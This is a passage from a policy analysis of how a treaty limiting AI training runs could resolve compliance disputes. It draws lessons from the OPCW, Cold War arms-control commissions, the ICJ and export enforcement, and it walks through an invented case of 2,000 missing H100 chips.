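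States have used the clarification procedure, with poor results. In October 2021, 45 states put formal questions to Russia about the 2020 nerve agent poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia responded with its own formal questions to Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, then circulated a critique of their answers, which the OPCW (2021) published. Britain and Germany complained that Russia had never answered the 45 states, according to Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia's questions about Navalny's poisoning* (2021). The Arms Control Association's *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny* concluded that the two sides disagreed on the basic facts.

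Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 five European governments said Russia had killed him with epibatidine, a toxin found in poisonous frogs. Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026) quotes Russia's representative offering an "expert discussion based on facts". On 5 March the five sent a formal request through the Council, and Russia replied on 13 March, within the deadline. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that France sent a further letter on 4 May, sixty days after the request. The letter suggests that Russia's reply had not settled the matter.

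A state can therefore meet a fixed deadline with a reply that doesn't answer the question. A chip treaty could reduce this problem by listing what a reply must contain, such as the serial number and present location of every missing chip, the site's electricity readings and any repair papers. The inspecting body could then treat a reply without these items as a failure to reply.

### Settling it in private

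The United States and the Soviet Union handled compliance questions more privately. In 1972 they agreed to limit some of their missiles and missile defences, and they created a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss such questions. Its delegates met in Geneva, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

The commission did fairly well in the 1970s. In 1976 the Soviets admitted they were late in dismantling 41 old missile launchers, and they finished the work within months. The Soviets also complained that shelters the Americans had put over missile silos during construction blocked the view of satellites, and the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller. When Washington asked about new silos that seemed to be for missiles, Moscow said they were for launch control, and later evidence supported this.

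Governments could correct all of these problems without a public confession. But the commission could not resolve the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the similar commission under the INF Treaty could not resolve the one over the 9M729 missile. Baker and colleagues quote the physicist Allan Krass, who wrote in 1985 that the purpose of such a commission should be "entirely on the side of preserving agreements". A commission with that purpose is well suited to clearing up a software error that doubled some chips' counts.

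Private talks are a bad place to build a case, because other states learn nothing from them and either side can stall. A chip treaty could limit the talks to, say, 14 days. Each side could also file a hash of every statement it makes there. Neither could then change its account without being caught if the dispute became public, and the statements could stay private if the two sides settled.

### Acting while the evidence is unclear

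Often the explanation will neither settle the matter nor prove a breach. Baker and colleagues list several responses to ambiguous findings, roughly from mild to severe, beginning with the request for clarification.

The next step is a focused investigation, in which the inspecting body applies its usual methods more intensively to one site or organisation, for example by sampling more chips or interviewing more staff. The IAEA does something similar when it makes a nuclear plant recount its whole stock, which takes time and money. Recounting chips would be easier. If an inspector needs a minute to read each serial number, 20,000 chips take 333 hours, or about 33 hours for a team of ten. The expense and disruption of a recount also encourage an honest operator to keep its records in order.

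If that fails, the inspecting body can ask for more intrusive checks than the treaty normally allows. The state's own employees might compare the declarations with what they know, and as a last resort foreign inspectors might read the code. The state would have to agree to these checks, and an innocent state may refuse in order to protect its secrets.

In extreme cases, the inspecting body could demand that the state switch off some or all of its declared chips during the investigation. This guarantees that no forbidden training run is continuing on those chips, but it does nothing about missing chips, which are the most likely reason for the alarm. At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour that Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates, switching off 18,000 chips for 30 days would cost about $26 million. A treaty would need to say who pays if the state turns out to be innocent, and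 should probably require several parties to approve the order.

Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, to stop a state from building up a large violation through many small, ambiguous ones. Suppose the treaty punishes only violations of which its members are 90 per cent sure. A state removes 200 chips at a time, always with an excuse that leaves the other members 30 per cent sure of a violation. After ten such incidents it has hidden 2,000 chips without being penalised. If each incident brought 30 per cent of the full penalty, the ten would bring three full penalties. An innocent state with ten real accidents would receive the same punishment, so reversible measures, such as delaying new chip deliveries or holding a deposit, would be fairer.

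Judging the incidents together would also help. If each of the ten has a 70 per cent chance of being innocent and they are independent, the chance that all ten are innocent is 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent. The other members could then be about 97 per cent sure that the state had broken the rules at least once, without knowing when. But the incidents may not be independent, because one bad cooling system could explain all ten.

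### Showing evidence without giving away secrets

Both sides have secrets to protect. The accuser may have a spy in the data centre, and the accused may run military programs or valuable commercial models there. Each method of protecting these secrets makes the evidence less convincing in some way.

Like an export agency, an accuser can use its intelligence only to tell inspectors where to go. Under the convention, a challenge request has to name the site, if possible by coordinates to the nearest second, and include all appropriate information behind the concern. This seems to let the accuser leave out how it got the information. But if the chips have left by the time the team arrives, the accuser has nothing to show and looks worse than before. The coordinates may also expose the source if only a few people knew about the building.

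Managed access protects the inspected state by letting its officials negotiate what inspectors may see. The officials may cover equipment, remove papers or admit only one inspector to a room. In return, they must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that whatever they covered is harmless. Officials can also let inspectors choose a share of the rooms at random to enter. If five rooms out of 100 hold hidden chips and inspectors choose ten, they have a 42 per cent chance of opening at least one of the five. For a 95 per cent chance, they would have to choose 45.

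The convention also lets the state log off its computers and turn off devices that display data. Inspectors lose little evidence this way in a chemical plant, but in a data centre they would lose most of it. A chip treaty should let the state cover its screens but require every chip to stay on and answer challenges. Even then, an accuser can always claim that the proof was in a room that inspectors did not enter.

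A test can also be limited to a yes-or-no output, with a program that reads the state's confidential records and reports only whether they comply with the rule. Baker and colleagues note that this answer reveals one bit (a single one or zero), while copying a large model could take terabytes. They warn that an output of even a few kilobytes might leak an algorithm. But nobody outside can see why the answer was "no", so the accused state can blame a bug. The parties could answer this objection in advance by publishing the program and running it on made-up records, some of which break the rule. The OPCW already tests laboratories in this way when it sends them control samples.

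Employees can check records that inspectors may not see. In a low-tech version from Baker and colleagues, the state loads its records onto an ordinary computer, and an employee compares them with what he or she knows of the work. A representative of each side supervises without seeing the screen. The inspecting body takes away only a hash of the records, which it uses to confirm that they are the ones the state declared. This costs almost nothing, but it persuades only people who think the employee would dare to report a lie.

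*Verification for International AI Governance* proposes the most ambitious option, a jointly verified data centre. Rival states would inspect its hardware and guard it together, perhaps in a neutral country. The accused state would send encrypted records there, and an agreed program would check them, report the result and erase them. Because the accused state would have helped to build and guard the centre, it could not easily claim that a foreign intelligence service had rigged it. Third states that took no part in the inspections would still have to rely on the two rivals' suspicion of each other. The result would also be only as reliable as the records, so the inspecting body would have to compare them with hashes filed before the dispute. Nobody has built such a centre, and it would be better to build one before a dispute begins.

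### Who decides

Different bodies can collect the evidence, judge it and choose the response. The table compares four candidates for making the finding.

| Decider | Speed | Independence | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | Days or weeks, if both want to settle | None, as each judges its own case | Either party |
| An expert secretariat | Weeks for a technical report, sometimes years to name a culprit | Fairly high, but its members pay for it | States that refuse access or money |
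| A political board | Days or weeks after a report | Limited, since votes often follow alliances | Depends on the voting rule |
| A court | Usually years | High | The accused, if it has not accepted the court's authority |

A secretariat is the best placed of the four to establish technical facts, but it depends on states. The OPCW's Director-General reminded the Council that the convention does not let the Secretariat start an investigation by itself (OPCW, 2025). A secretariat also needs states to give it access. The OPCW had verified the destruction of Syria's declared chemical weapons by 2014, but in May 2026 its inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of munitions that the old government had hidden, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. They found the munitions only after that government had fallen.

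Unpaid dues can also stall a treaty body's work. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. There is no sign that the United States was trying to influence an investigation, but a state that wanted to could withhold its dues. A chip treaty could require members to pay two years in advance.

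A political board can act faster and impose penalties. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, a year after investigators first blamed its air force for chemical attacks. They restored the rights in July 2026 because of a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Losing a vote is a mild penalty, but no single state could veto it, whereas any permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions.

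Courts are the most independent and the slowest. Bosnia's genocide case at the ICJ lasted from 1993 to 2007. The Court can order temporary measures much sooner, as it did within three weeks in that case. Even after a judgment, enforcement can return to the Security Council. The United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with the Court's 1986 ruling in favor of Nicaragua.

Drafters could have the secretariat report the facts and the board adopt the report as a finding unless three-quarters of its members vote against it within 30 days, with neither disputing state voting. This adapts the convention's rule for stopping inspections. The World Trade Organization has used a stronger version, in which a ruling stands unless every member rejects it. That system broke down in 2019, after the United States had blocked the appointment of appeal judges for years, so that losing states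 could appeal to a body with no members. Any step that needs unanimous consent, including an appointment, can give one state a veto.

Automatic adoption would also make the secretariat's mistakes more harmful. Governments may accept automatic adoption of a narrow finding, such as that a state did not account for certain chips, but insist that sanctions require a vote in favor.

### Two thousand missing chips

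Suppose 2,000 of 20,000 declared H100s stop reporting at 2 a.m. one day. They are in 250 servers in one hall and are worth about $60 million. About 20 would fail on a normal day, so the 2,000 must have stopped reporting for a common reason.

The table compares two versions of this invented case. In both, the hall's owner has secretly taken the GPUs out of their servers and sent them abroad. In the left column, the owner is a cloud company in Malaysia, and BIS investigates. In the right column, the owner is a government that distrusts the United States and has joined a treaty limiting training runs, with deadlines copied from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

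| Export enforcement | Treaty |
|---|---|
| **Day 0.** Nvidia's software reports the loss to BIS. The company blames a power failure. But 2,000 other GPUs on the same power line are still answering. | **Day 0.** The treaty's log shows the loss, and a device at the site's network entrance has acknowledged each challenge. The state blames a power failure. The other GPUs on the line answer this too, if inspectors mapped the wiring earlier. |
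| **Day 7.** The company says a cooling fault damaged the servers, and that they are in a warehouse awaiting repair. BIS asks for the paperwork. The manufacturer has no record of a repair request. | **Day 11.** The state replies on the last permitted day that the servers are at a military depot for repair. It has logged no fault and no move, although the treaty required entries for both on the day. |
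| **Day 20.** With Malaysia's consent, BIS officers switch on 20 of the servers. None contains a GPU. The company says thieves must have taken them. It has told neither the police nor its insurer. | **Day 22.** Another member requests a challenge inspection. The board has 12 hours to stop it, and only nine members vote to do so. |
| **Day 25.** BIS tells American suppliers that they need a licence for any further sale to the company. The company protests that it is the victim, but BIS needs to show only a risk. | **Day 27.** Inspectors enter the hall and the depot. They find 250 empty rack spaces and 250 servers without GPUs. The state now says thieves took them. Inspectors ask for the police file and for interviews with the guards. |
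| **Day 40.** One of the missing GPUs answers a server in Hong Kong within two milliseconds. The company says somebody forged the reply. A freight invoice and a payment, which BIS obtained separately, also lead to Hong Kong. | **Day 40.** One of the missing GPUs answers a server in another country. The state says Washington forged the reply with a key that Nvidia had kept. Inspectors cannot exclude this, so they ask the other country to let them see the chip. |
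| **Day 90.** A committee of American officials votes to put the company on the Entity List. | **Day 61.** The final report records that 2,000 chips are missing and that the state has produced no police file. **Day 75.** The board finds that the state failed to account for them. |

On paper, a finding under the treaty comes sooner than BIS adds the company to the Entity List, but BIS has already restricted the company's supplies by day 25. The treaty's dates are also optimistic, because they assume that the state admits the team on time and that the board votes two weeks after the report. The questions about Navalny's death show how long a dispute can last when the accused state replies on time and concedes nothing.

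By day 40, BIS has enough evidence for an Entity List addition, and probably for a civil penalty of up to $120 million. The freight invoice and payment would be good initial evidence for a criminal case.

Suppose the left-hand file concerned the distrustful government's chips instead, and Washington gave it to the treaty's members. The first report came from Nvidia's software. American officers opened the servers, and that government would ask whether they had removed the GPUs themselves. Nvidia's certificate supports the reply from Hong Kong, and American investigators supplied the invoice. A friendly government might be convinced, but a government that thinks the United States would fabricate evidence would not treat these items as independent, because one accuser could have forged them all.

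Independent confirmation of the method would not fully solve this. In November 2026 Ukraine published a national report on Russia's use of riot control agents in the war. The UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* said the report's conclusions were clear and that the OPCW's Secretariat had confirmed that the method met OPCW standards. Britain still asked for the OPCW itself to identify those responsible.

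The chip abroad could help the treaty's inspectors more than anything in the American file. If the other country lets them examine it, they can compare its serial number with the register that the accused state signed. The state can then no longer say that somebody forged a message, because the inspectors have seen the chip itself. It can still say that thieves sold the chip, but then it has to explain why it never reported a $60 million theft.

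The board's finding on day 75 is narrow because 2,000 H100s would need about four years to reach the treaty's training limit. The board could be right to worry that these chips had joined others at a hidden site, but it would need evidence of the site.

An innocent owner could lose 2,000 chips to thieves, but it would act differently from a guilty one from the first day. Its log would contain the break-in and the police report before anyone asked. It would let inspectors into the hall early because it would want help tracing the serial numbers. On day 11 it could identify the missing chips, and the board could record the theft and correct the register without finding against anyone. An innocent owner that panicked and invented a power failure on day 0 would have a much harder time proving its innocence, even if everything it said afterward was true.
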